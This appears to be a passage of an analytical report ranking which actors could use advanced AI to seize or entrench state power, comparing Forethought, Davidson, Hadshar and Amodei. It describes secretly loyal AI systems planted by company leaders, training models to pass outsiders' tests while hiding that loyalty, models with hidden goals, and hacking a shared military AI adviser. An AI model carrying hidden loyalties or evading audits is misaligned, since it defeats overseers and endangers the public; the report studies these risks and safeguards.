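The threat to leave would weaken too, though this doesn't always favour the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to get their chief executive reinstated. Had AI done most of the company's research, the directors could have let the staff who signed the letter go and carried on, provided they controlled the systems. In a future dispute of this kind, control of access to the systems may matter more than staff support.

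### Obstacles to a company takeover

A chief executive who escaped all these checks and wanted to take over a state would still face several obstacles, which Davidson described in his interview with Filan. A secret loyalty built into a model has to stay secret, perhaps for years. A new testing method could expose it long after release if anyone had kept a copy of the model, and colleagues might find traces in the training records. A president who openly demands loyal AI systems doesn't run the risk of exposure.

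The armed forces are another obstacle. Davidson expects them to use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, rather than one model in identical robot soldiers. A company's general model would have to help design much of that equipment and make sure the company could later control all of it. Human reviewers at the arms manufacturers, or simpler AI systems, might notice the tampering. Armies worry about Chinese spies inside AI companies and have serious security practices, so they might also look for it.

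But a plotter may not need all of it. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Having a variety of systems protects a state only if the remaining ones resist, and a cautious designer may well tell them to wait for orders. Davidson suggests giving different suppliers power over the same machine, so that one company's AI could steer a robot and another's could shut it down.

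Vetting has a similar gap. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that if one supplier were far ahead, only its own systems might be good enough to check its products. Slow military purchasing doesn't reassure her either, because an army that has bought little AI has had little practice vetting it, and she fears a long delay followed by a rush.

Filan raised the danger that a model with a hidden loyalty might also have hidden goals of its own. He thought even a 5% chance of this should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

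Davidson only partly agreed. He said a company might have better tests than outsiders, and could train the model to pass the outsiders' tests without training it to pass the company's. He also pointed out that companies may release such systems widely anyway, so a plotter would consider only the added risk. If a plot increased AI deployment by 20%, and the risk grew in proportion, a 5% risk would become 6%. The deterrent is stronger for a leader who would otherwise have kept the model out of the army.

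The last obstacle is the leader's own conscience or nerve, since they may be unwilling to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. But a leader who takes more power in small steps, with few effective checks along the way, may never face such a clear choice.

### Influence without a takeover

Hadshar co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Davidson, but she gives more weight than he does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening. She doesn't put odds on the routes, but she says that one company could build a secret robot army and take over the world only after an extremely fast jump in AI capability, while economic and political influence could grow without one. On that reasoning, gradual influence is the likelier route for a company.

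She expects companies to use their AI to turn public opinion against opponents and to make deals with anyone who might block them. In her example of a country like the United States, elections continue, but party officials choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Few people have jobs, so voters choose whoever offers the best state benefits. A small group of wealthy people decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

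AI would make money more powerful in this kind of politics. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and large organisations become hard to run. With AI, a billionaire could pay to run more copies of a model instead of having to find willing workers. Hadshar also expects journalists and courts to rely on AI to keep up with events, so a slight bias in a widely used model could affect the people whose job is to notice abuses.

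Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that even the richest people can't simply decide policy today, that voters distrust AI companies, and that other powerful people would resist. Hadshar replied that war and unemployment might distract them, and that owners of capital might become rich enough not to mind. They might also find it hard to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power.

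Much of the earlier case against a company takeover doesn't apply to gradual influence, which needs no soldiers or hidden loyalty. A modest wish for more power is enough of a motive. Multiplying the factors therefore gives a chief executive a much higher score for gaining influence than for seizing a state. But influence is easier to lose than control of a state. Several companies would compete for it, and as long as governments can tax, regulate or break them up, it falls short of the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs define.

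Hadshar uses countries that rely on oil revenue to consider at what point that might change. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of public revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where she says the ruling family treats the state's wealth as its own. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil revenue arrived, or because it never depended on oil as heavily as the others. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions may not be enough to protect a democracy that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies.

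## How do heads of state, ruling parties, militaries and small coalitions score?

A head of state has legal authority and armed force, which the leaders of AI companies lack. But most governments buy their frontier AI from those companies, so a head of state's means depend partly on contracts. Generals have force but little legal authority. Ruling parties in autocracies have both, and few courts or voters can stop them.

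### Elected heads of state

Davidson told Filan that a president could carry out an executive coup using only AI systems that openly obey the president. The president would argue that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have, and would use political strength to override critics. Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that a president could succeed with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist but no loyal machines, though such a president would probably ask the strategist how to get them.

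The law might not prevent a US president from having an army of robots loyal to the president. Davidson thinks the framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but they wrote no rule about robot soldiers, so he can't be confident that such an army would be illegal. Filan added that American judges tend to follow a law's text over what its writers intended, which could increase the risk.

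Loyal AI could also help a president concentrate power without using soldiers. Forethought points out that governments rarely use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. A tax office that can audit 1% of companies today might use AI to examine all of them, and a leader could order it to pursue only those whose owners fund the opposition.

Venezuela and Hungary show how far an elected leader can concentrate power without advanced AI. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson describes Venezuela as a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. Army officers detained Chávez for about two days in April 2002, but he returned to power and later won re-election. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, set up a Constituent Assembly in 2017. It never wrote a constitution, but it took powers that let it replace the legislature, according to la diaria's *Delcy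 Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026).

Venezuela's electoral council declared Maduro re-elected in 2024, and the opposition alleged fraud. Blu Radio's *La ruta de EEUU para Venezuela* reports that a US official called the Supreme Court an instrument of Maduro's regime, though the United States is not a neutral source. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

Nicolás Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who had led the Constituent Assembly, became acting president. In October she promised elections but set no date, and said her knowledge of the state made her the right person to lead the change, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Venezuelans had failed to remove the government in 27 years, and some of the same officials stayed in charge after a foreign army captured its leader.

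In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution in 2011, and his government forced hundreds of judges to retire under a law that the Constitutional Court partly struck down. Reporters Without Borders estimated that friendly owners gave the party control of about 80% of the media market's resources, according to Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie*. Orbán denies damaging democracy and has said that voters gave him a mandate for his laws.

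ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that in April 2026 Hungary's opposition party Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament and Orbán's party won 52, although Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people no longer really considered Hungary a democracy. Hungary's opposition could still win an election under rules its opponents had written, whereas Venezuela's faced an electoral council that could bar candidates and a court that could annul results. An analyst should therefore pay most attention to who counts the votes and who settles disputes about them. Forethought is especially worried about leaders replacing the staff of electoral commissions with loyal AI.

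Hungary also faced outside pressure from the European Union, which began withholding billions of euros in 2021 over corruption and the erosion of democracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026). Nobody has comparable influence over the United States or China, where the most advanced AI is likely to appear.

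Péter Magyar, Orbán's successor, now has the means that Orbán built up, and his two-thirds majority lets him change the constitution. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, credits the new government with energy and conviction in rebuilding democracy, despite "occasional stumbles". Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thinks undoing Orbán's changes will be harder than defeating him. ČT24 reports questions about whether Magyar's government is itself overstepping the rule of law. Magyar says its pursuit of former officials must respect the law. Those investigations may also give other leaders a reason to cling to office, since they can see what happens to senior officials when their government loses.

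The main objection to ranking elected leaders highly is that few of them concentrate power as much as Chávez or Orbán did. 80,000 Hours says democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Davidson thinks a president would struggle to get American soldiers to help with a coup, because they are strongly committed to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. This protection is strong today, but it depends on the army needing those soldiers.

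### Autocratic leaders and ruling parties

Davidson told Filan that fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia are "at very large risk of an executive coup" in the long run. He said their leaders have already done at least half of what an elected leader would have to do to stage one, and could use their existing power to push loyal AI into the army and the government. He gave no probability, and said the problem sometimes feels hopeless to him.

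Whether using AI to concentrate power counts as seizing power or entrenching it depends on who loses out. If the Chinese Communist Party used AI to watch citizens more closely, it would be protecting a position it has held since 1949. Davidson said an executive coup in China might only cement the existing system. But a leader who used loyal machines to rule without the rest of the party would take power from people who now have some.

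Davidson thinks many officers would not follow the party's orders if it did something truly terrible. The party also works to keep workers content because it depends on them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that generals and perhaps the top thousand people in the party might oppose a system that left a handful in control. Davidson agreed, and argued that everyone should therefore be able to find out whom the AI systems obey.

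Armed allies can turn on a government, as happened in Russia in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow. He said he was protesting against the military leadership, not trying to overthrow the government. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. A president with loyal machines would have less need for armed allies like Prigozhin and less reason to fear them.

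Entrenching an existing regime can matter as much as a seizure of power. A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has a 22% chance of surviving another 50 years. If AI surveillance and obedient forces cut the yearly risk to 0.3%, its chance of surviving rises to 86%. An analyst who only estimated the probability of a coup would miss this change. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration would cover it, because it includes how hard an order is to reverse.

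The main objection is that autocratic rulers may not trust AI. A ruler who has spent years setting rival forces against each other might hesitate to put them all under the control of one system, particularly one built by foreigners or a few engineers.

### China's access to frontier AI

Chinese companies seem to be close behind the American leaders, judging by Xiaomi's score on the Artificial Analysis index and by how little open-weight models in general lag. Neither measure covers systems that a Chinese company or the army might keep secret.

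Computing power is probably a bigger constraint. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. A Chinese company with a nearly equal model may therefore not be able to run as many copies of it.

To entrench themselves at home, China's leaders need better AI than their citizens and party rivals can use, not the best AI in the world. Open-weight models narrow this advantage a little, but the state can control the large data centres. It also has more legal power over companies than the US government does. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese company would find it much harder to publicly refuse the military, as Anthropic did in the United States.

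Other autocracies' access to powerful AI may depend on China. Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to countries at high risk of a coup. Davidson thought they might also sell systems with safeguards against being used in coups. But he worried that either policy would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell access to autocracies that want it.

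### Military leaders

Generals command more armed force than anyone else, and soldiers have carried out most recorded coups. But most armies don't build frontier AI, and in a democracy civilians usually decide which systems to buy. In the dispute with Anthropic, for instance, Hegseth, a civilian, cut the company off.

Officers also tend to lack a mandate to govern. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders became so unpopular that they returned the country to a more democratic government. He thinks advanced AI could weaken this check by replacing the workers and officials whose cooperation a junta needs.

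Whether automation strengthens generals or the civilians above them depends on whose orders the machines follow. Suppose a president's illegal order has to pass through five officers, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing it. All five obey 17% of the time. If machines that obey the president replace three of the officers, the order gets through 49% of the time. If they replace all five, it always gets through because no officer is left to refuse it.

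Officers gain power instead if they hold the access codes and the president has to go through them. A general who commands thousands of machines no longer has to persuade the colonels who used to command the soldiers. Davidson suspects that the people who buy and configure military software would be better placed to change the machines' loyalties than the admirals who use them.

Armies could end up with either arrangement by treating AI like other equipment. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that it makes sense for a weapon with little autonomy to do whatever its operator orders, since the operator is responsible if the order is illegal. If armies keep this rule as weapons become more autonomous, they could have robots that would obey an order to carry out a coup. Forethought suggests dividing control, either by putting junior officers in charge of small groups of machines or requiring several people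 to approve orders to large ones. It also suggests a human-controlled switch that can turn the machines off without relying on the AI's judgement.

AI could also help officers stage a more traditional coup. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most of an army's staff rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best. A few senior officials cleared to use the strongest cyber tools hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Earlier plotters captured radio stations to create the same impression. Armed forces that use several independent advisers would be harder to fool.

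The argument against ranking generals low is that the risk they pose varies greatly between countries. Another coup attempt is much more likely in a country that has had one recently, so a general is probably the person to worry about there. But few such countries are near the frontier of AI, so a successful plotter would be unlikely to control much beyond that country's borders.

### Small coalitions

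People who lack something they need to seize power can look for a partner who has it. Manuel Bonilla, a former president of Honduras, had a claim to rule the country but couldn't pay for an invasion. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader who had money but no such claim, paid for a ship and weapons for him. Bonilla invaded with a force that included American mercenaries, soon regained the presidency and granted Zemurray's company generous concessions.

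The invented actors P (the reluctant commander) and R (who is ambitious but has few resources) could make a similar deal. If they could combine their best scores, they would score 0.9 on every factor, for a product of 0.73, compared with 0.08 for P alone and 0.13 for R alone.

The pair also have to trust each other, keep the plan secret and avoid betraying one another before they win. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 70% and 60%, each given the ones before:

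0.73 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15

This is only slightly better than R alone. The coalition stops being an improvement if the three chances together fall below about 17%.

Combining the best scores also exaggerates what the coalition gains, because R's ambition doesn't become P's and R can't use the soldiers unless P agrees. If R's arguments raise P's motive from 0.1 to 0.3, the product is 0.24 before the deductions and about 0.05 after them, so each would do better alone. Partners can pool their means, but any essential partner can stop the plan by refusing to take part. A coalition is most dangerous when R can frighten or persuade P, for example by claiming that a rival is about to take over.

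AI gives coalition members more reason to fear betrayal. Forethought warns that new rulers could replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems. Zemurray and Bonilla still needed each other after they won, but once such systems are in place, the head of an AI company may no longer need the general who helped them win.

Suppose the general values a share of power at 10 and loses 10 if the plot fails or his partner betrays him. He joins if his chance of winning and keeping his share is above 50%. If the plot has an 80% chance of succeeding and his partner has a 90% chance of keeping the promise to share power, his chance is 72%. If he thinks his partner is only 60% likely to keep the promise, it falls to 48% and he stays out. Plotters could reassure each other by building machines that obey only joint orders, which resembles one of Forethought's safeguards against coups. This design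 protects the public only if the people who must agree have different interests.

A coalition can also form openly. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese rivals only months behind. The US government merges all American AI development into one project under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

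By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president tries to block a merger that would give Apex and Paradox AI 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he succeeds, so he gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and filter what everyone else sees.

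Three seats out of nine give Apex more influence than their share suggests if their holders vote together. If the other six members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, Apex gets the two extra votes it needs for a majority 89% of the time. If advice from Apex's systems makes each of the six 60% likely to agree with Apex, that rises to 96%.

In this story the government provides legal authority, the companies provide AI, and official secrecy and fear of China provide the opportunity. Nobody has to plan a coup at the start. But the scenario, which 80,000 Hours calls "very stylised", depends on one company supplying the advice that everybody uses. If officials had been able to check Apex's forecasts with a rival company's systems, the president might have blocked the merger.

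### The actors compared

The table ranks the actors by how likely they are, over the next few years, to gain or permanently secure control of a country that builds frontier AI or can easily buy it. The order is a judgement. Each entry is marked "evidence" if it rests mainly on records of what such actors possess or have done, and "judgement" if it rests mainly on argument.

| Actor | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Main objection to this place |
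|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autocratic leaders and ruling parties | High: force, courts and, in China, near-frontier AI (evidence) | High for keeping power (evidence); unclear for ruling without the party (judgement) | High: few independent checks (evidence) | They would mostly be securing power they already have, and party elites may resist one-person rule |
| 2. Elected heads of state | High: legal command of force (evidence) | Varies: about one in ten Latin American presidents in one study tried to get around term limits (evidence) | Medium: courts, elections and officials who can refuse (evidence) | Full breakdown is rare, and Hungary's voters removed Orbán |
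| 3. Small coalitions | High if the members pool what they have (judgement) | Limited by the most reluctant essential member (judgement) | Medium: a secret joint project could hide a lot (judgement) | Distrust and leaks may stop them early |
| 4. AI company leaders | Earliest access to the best AI, but almost no force or legal authority (evidence) | Medium for influence, low for seizing a state (judgement) | High for influence, low for seizing a state (judgement) | A very fast jump in AI could supply the missing force |
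| 5. Military leaders | High in force (evidence); low in frontier AI (judgement) | Low in established democracies (judgement) | Low where soldiers expect each other to refuse (evidence) | Soldiers carried out most past coups and would rank first in many poorer countries |

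## Which rankings have been published, and why do they differ?

Few writers on AI rank the actors who might use it to concentrate power. Amodei has published the clearest ranking, and as Anthropic's chief executive he belongs to one of the groups he ranks. Others name similar actors without ranking them, or name a different actor as most likely for each route to power.

### Amodei's order of severity

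In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of very capable AI, listed the actors he worries might misuse AI to wield or seize power. He put them "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party
2. Democracies competitive in AI
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

He worries about actors that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression.

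Amodei ranks China first because it combines all three. He writes that China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic, runs a high-tech surveillance state and has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

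He ranks democracies second, even though he thinks they need AI weapons and intelligence tools to counter autocracies. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy's army and spy agencies from turning on its own citizens. But AI tools need so few operators that a small group might get around these safeguards, which he says are already eroding in some democracies.

Most other autocracies have no company that builds frontier models. Some have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and their governments could seize them and run the models inside. Amodei considers this a smaller danger than China because these governments could not use the data centres to develop better models. He adds in a note that such data centres could help democracies compete with China and pose little risk unless they are very large.

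AI companies come last. They train the best models, know most about how to use them, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or look very suspicious. He singles out the danger that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

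Later in 2026, Amodei warned more generally in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". His examples there concern the state: a drone army might obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would resist, and an AI system might infer the details of every citizen's private life from widely available information.

### Forethought's answer depends on the route

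Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, in that order, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It doesn't say that the order is a ranking, and it gives no scores. It compares them separately for each route to a coup.

| Route | Likeliest actors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that openly obey one leader | Heads of state and military officials | They already have authority over the army |
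| AI systems with secret loyalties | Executives of a leading AI project | They direct the systems that build the next generation |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Executives or senior government officials | They can demand unrestricted access on grounds of security or productivity |

Who ranks first depends on which route to a coup is most likely. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Someone could exploit a flawed chain of command, hidden loyalties in the AI systems, or weak computer security, or could secretly build a new force. Only the last doesn't require the state's own army to have deployed autonomous weapons. If armies automate slowly, a head of state has fewer of these weapons to command, and AI project leaders become relatively more dangerous.

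A project leader in this sense need not run a company. One of Forethought's fictional scenarios begins in 2030, when the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Forethought would count Reeves as a project leader, but on Amodei's list he would come under "democracies competitive in AI".

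80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile that came before the charity's longer overview, sets out three routes without ranking them:

- AI developers could seize control, either through secretly loyal systems or by gathering enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power.
- Military leaders, or a hostile foreign government, could make an army's AI loyal to them.
- Political leaders could entrench themselves, for example by using AI surveillance against the opposition.

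These correspond closely to Forethought's three groups, but the agreement adds little evidence because the profile, by its own account, draws largely on Forethought's report. Davidson, who co-wrote the report, has said in interviews that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, so he and Amodei are closer on autocracies than their published lists suggest.

### A proposed index of power

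Some researchers would rather measure power than rank who might use AI to concentrate it. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI changes the power that universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments hold over one another. It treats power as a relationship, because a company may have a lot of power over its users and very little over a court.

For each pair of actors, experts would assess several dimensions:

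- the resources one actor has;
- the ways it can use them to influence the other;
- which parts of the other's behaviour it can affect;
- how far it can change the likelihood of each action;
- what it costs one side to exert influence and the other to comply.

Suppose a government passes a law that fines AI companies for hiding accidents. Its resource is legal authority, which it uses through the law. The law might raise the chance that a company reports an accident from 30% to 90%, an increase of 60 percentage points. The government pays for inspectors, and the company pays for better records.

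The designers would combine an actor's separate relationships into a profile of its power over everyone else. They are wary of reducing the profile to one number, because money and legal authority may not be comparable. To choose the measures, they propose the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again until their views stop changing.

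The proposal contains no scores yet. Its designers judge from recent trends, including growing private investment in AI and the availability of highly capable models, that the largest gaps are opening between the technology sector and everyone else. Amodei puts AI companies last, but he ranks the danger of repression and takeover, whereas the index is about how fast influence is shifting, including through lawful means such as research funding and lobbying. The two judgements are compatible because a group can gain power faster than any other and still have less of it than a government.

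The index would also leave out motive. It would show what actors could make others do, but not whether they would abuse that power. It currently puts all governments in one group, so it couldn't distinguish a president from the regulator who is supposed to restrain an AI company, or China from Norway. Its designers say the final version might divide the groups further.

### Countries on one list, offices on the other

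Amodei mostly ranks countries, while Forethought names types of leader, such as heads of state, generals and project leaders. China and the United States both have leaders of each type, so the two lists can look very different even if both are right.

The table shows how, using invented numbers. It takes 100 imagined cases in which AI lets somebody seize or permanently secure control of a country, and sorts them by place and by who is responsible.

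| Place | AI project leaders | Heads of state and ruling parties | Military officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 52 | 4 | 57 |
| Democracies competitive in AI | 12 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| Other non-democracies with large data centres | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 15 | 100 |

Political and military leaders together account for 56 cases in China, 17 in the democracies and 14 in the other non-democracies. AI project leaders account for 13 across all three. Amodei ranks the four groups in this order. But in the democracies alone, project leaders account for 12 cases, heads of state for 10 and military officials for 7, and Forethought names them in that order.

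Forethought says its account of the risk applies to any political system, but it designed its recommendations for democracies and emphasises that coups could happen even in well-established ones. Its account is more useful for working out which American office to watch, while Amodei's list is more useful for deciding which countries should be able to buy advanced chips.

### Seizing power, keeping it and extending it abroad

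Forethought is concerned with coups. Amodei includes governments that use AI to strengthen the power they already have, so an established autocracy ranks much higher in his ranking.

Suppose that without advanced AI, country A has an 80% chance of being an autocracy in 2050 and country B has a 5% chance. Advanced AI raises A's chance to 95% and B's to 20%. A ranks far ahead by the overall chance of autocracy, but the two tie by how much AI adds, which is 15 percentage points for each. B ranks first by proportional increase, because its risk quadruples while A's rises by less than a fifth. People who disagree about whether China or the United States is the greater worry may be using different measures.

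Amodei also warns that repression at home and conquest abroad could together produce a global dictatorship. He says that if one country's military controlled a vast workforce of AI systems and no other country had anything equivalent, the others could hardly defend themselves. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his argument strange. He cites the danger from China as a reason for Anthropic to help the US government build up its military technology, but concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI.

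The objection has some force, because a government that oppresses its own citizens might have no plans to conquer anyone, and a democracy might attack other countries. A ranking of the risk of world domination alone would start with which country has the strongest AI, and Amodei himself says that is the United States. China's place at the top depends on its record of repression, and on a judgement that a repressive government would do more harm with a lead over other countries than an elected one would.

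Amodei replies, in part, that a balance of power would not be enough. Several powers with strong AI might be unable to defeat one another, but each could still repress its own people permanently. He compares this to the rival blocs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. So he has reason to care about repression in China even if China never becomes able to dominate other countries. This supports his inclusion of domestic repression, but it doesn't show that an American lead would be safe for everyone else.

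### Amodei's list with different weights

Amodei gives no weights for his three criteria, but his order implies that access to AI can't count for very much on its own. He ranks the United States below China even though it leads China in AI. Companies have excellent access to AI, but he ranks them last, even behind countries that can't train a frontier model.

The table gives each group a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The scores are a rough reading of Amodei's reasons, and he might score the groups differently. The last three columns show weighted averages. The first weights the three criteria equally, and the other two leave out repression and divide the weight between access to AI and political power.

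| Group | Access to AI | Political power | Record of repression | Equal weights | 60% access, 40% power | 90% access, 10% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Democracies competitive in AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Non-democracies with large data centres | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| AI companies | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

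Equal weights reproduce Amodei's order. With these scores, any weight above about 45% on access to AI contradicts his list by putting companies above the non-democracies with data centres. Any weight above about 56% on repression also contradicts it, by putting those non-democracies above the democracies.

Forethought doesn't state any weights either, but its reasoning supports the last two columns. It ignores a leader's record of repression because it thinks a clear opportunity could tempt leaders who had never considered a coup. With 60% of the weight on access, the democracies lead China by only 0.02, so a small change in the scores would reverse their order. Companies rise to third, well above the non-democracies. With 90% on access, companies come first, but that weight makes sense only if AI can supply almost everything else an actor needs.

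Multiplying the scores gives yet another order. China stays far ahead, but the non-democracies move into second place with 0.17, against 0.14 for the democracies, because the democracies score low on repression. Amodei doesn't make clear which rule he has in mind. He joins the criteria with "or", which suggests that one is enough to cause concern, but he then explains China's position by its combination of all three.

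These weights depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. Amodei thinks AI more capable than any human expert might be a year or two away, and he expects the critical period to fall within the next several years. If so, existing police forces, armies and surveillance networks matter a great deal, because others would not have time to build their own. Forethought considers it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years. That would give a company leader more time to acquire what the company lacks, and an army more time to buy machines that someone could turn against the state.

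### Different orders lead to different safeguards

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies follow from the essay's ranking. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China, and to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals.

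Forethought warns that if an army automates too quickly, a head of state could use its machines in a coup, which is a problem for the second of these policies. Someone who ranks China first may accept this risk in order to keep up, but someone who worries mainly about elected leaders would want to automate more slowly.

Amodei acknowledges the tension, and the limits he proposes for democracies are similar to Forethought's. He regards mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda as illegitimate in any democracy. He is less absolute about autonomous weapons, which also have defensive uses, but he fears that a few people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Forethought likewise recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Both therefore support a safeguard against elected leaders and generals, but they disagree about how much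 time the rivalry with China leaves to establish it.

### When a company head does the ranking

Amodei, who heads an AI company, calls it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies in his ranking. His position gives readers a reason to discount where he places his own industry. Suppose a company head would rank companies last of the four dangers 95% of the time if they really were the smallest, and 80% of the time if they were not. A reader who thought it 50% likely that companies were the smallest danger should then move only to 54% on learning his opinion. A well-informed outsider with no stake might rank companies last 70% of the time if they were the smallest and 20% if they were not, so the same opinion from the outsider would move that reader to 78%.

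This affects only how much weight his opinion deserves. Others can check his reasons, and the main one is sound, since AI companies do lack armies and legal authority.

His commercial interests affect other parts of the list too. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and democratic governments are among its customers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

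Self-interest explains the second-place ranking of democracies less well, because a supplier gains little by warning that its customers might turn AI on their own citizens. A month after the essay, Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's last two restrictions on the Department of War, which put a large part of the company's business at risk. That refusal is much better evidence than the essay that he believes what he wrote about democracies.

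The evidence on companies is weaker. Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for AI companies. He suggests they could promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. In the later essay he proposes compulsory outside tests of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His list does not include misuse by a company's own leaders. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a voting majority on most matters that November.

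Other insiders have also seen someone else as the danger, both in the early emails about control of OpenAI and in the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. A ranking by any of these insiders is most informative where it counts against the person who made it.

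## Which actors do such rankings overlook?

Every actor in the rankings so far is famous or holds a prominent post, such as president, party leader, general or head of an AI company. These people may deserve their places, but analysts would probably list them even if they didn't, because well-known people come to mind first and there is little information about anyone else.

### Why the famous come first

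In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people listen to lists of men's and women's names. Each list had slightly fewer names of one sex, but those names were more famous, and most listeners thought there were more of them. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. An analyst listing possible usurpers is likely to do the same, and so to think of the head of OpenAI but overlook the person who runs its computing clusters.

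The usual ways of scoring motive also depend on the person being a public figure. Winter's method needs speeches, Hermann's needs interviews, and Arana Araya's needs experts who have followed a president's career. Analysts have few such sources for a deputy minister or a head of security, so they have to guess a score or leave the person out, and leaving someone out has the same effect as scoring them zero.

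A clean record is also weaker evidence of good intentions when the person is obscure. Suppose 10% of both famous and obscure officials are power-seekers, and journalists notice a warning sign in 60% of famous power-seekers and 10% of other famous officials. A famous official with no warning signs then has a 4.7% chance of being a power-seeker. Nobody watches obscure officials closely, so suppose a sign comes to light for only 5% of the power-seekers among them and 1% of the rest. An obscure official with no warning signs then has a 9.6% chance. Careful plotters also hide the motive that the ranking tries to score, so the chance for a famous official with a clean record may be higher than 4.7%.

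### Coups by little-known officers

A list of the most powerful people in Libya in early 1969, or in Liberia in early 1980, would have left out the man who was about to take over. In September 1969 a group of junior officers overthrew King Idris of Libya while he was abroad. Their leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was 27, and they didn't announce his name at first. He ruled for 42 years. In April 1980 Samuel Doe, a master sergeant in the Liberian army, stormed the president's residence with sixteen other enlisted men. They killed President William Tolbert, and Doe ruled until rebels killed him in 1990.

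Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Some were led from the top of the army, usually by generals, but middle-ranking officers (majors to colonels) and lower ranks (captains, junior officers and enlisted men) led 197 of them, or 42%. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Singh found that a coup is more likely to succeed the higher its leaders' rank, because senior officers have the connections and influence to convince others that the coup has already won.

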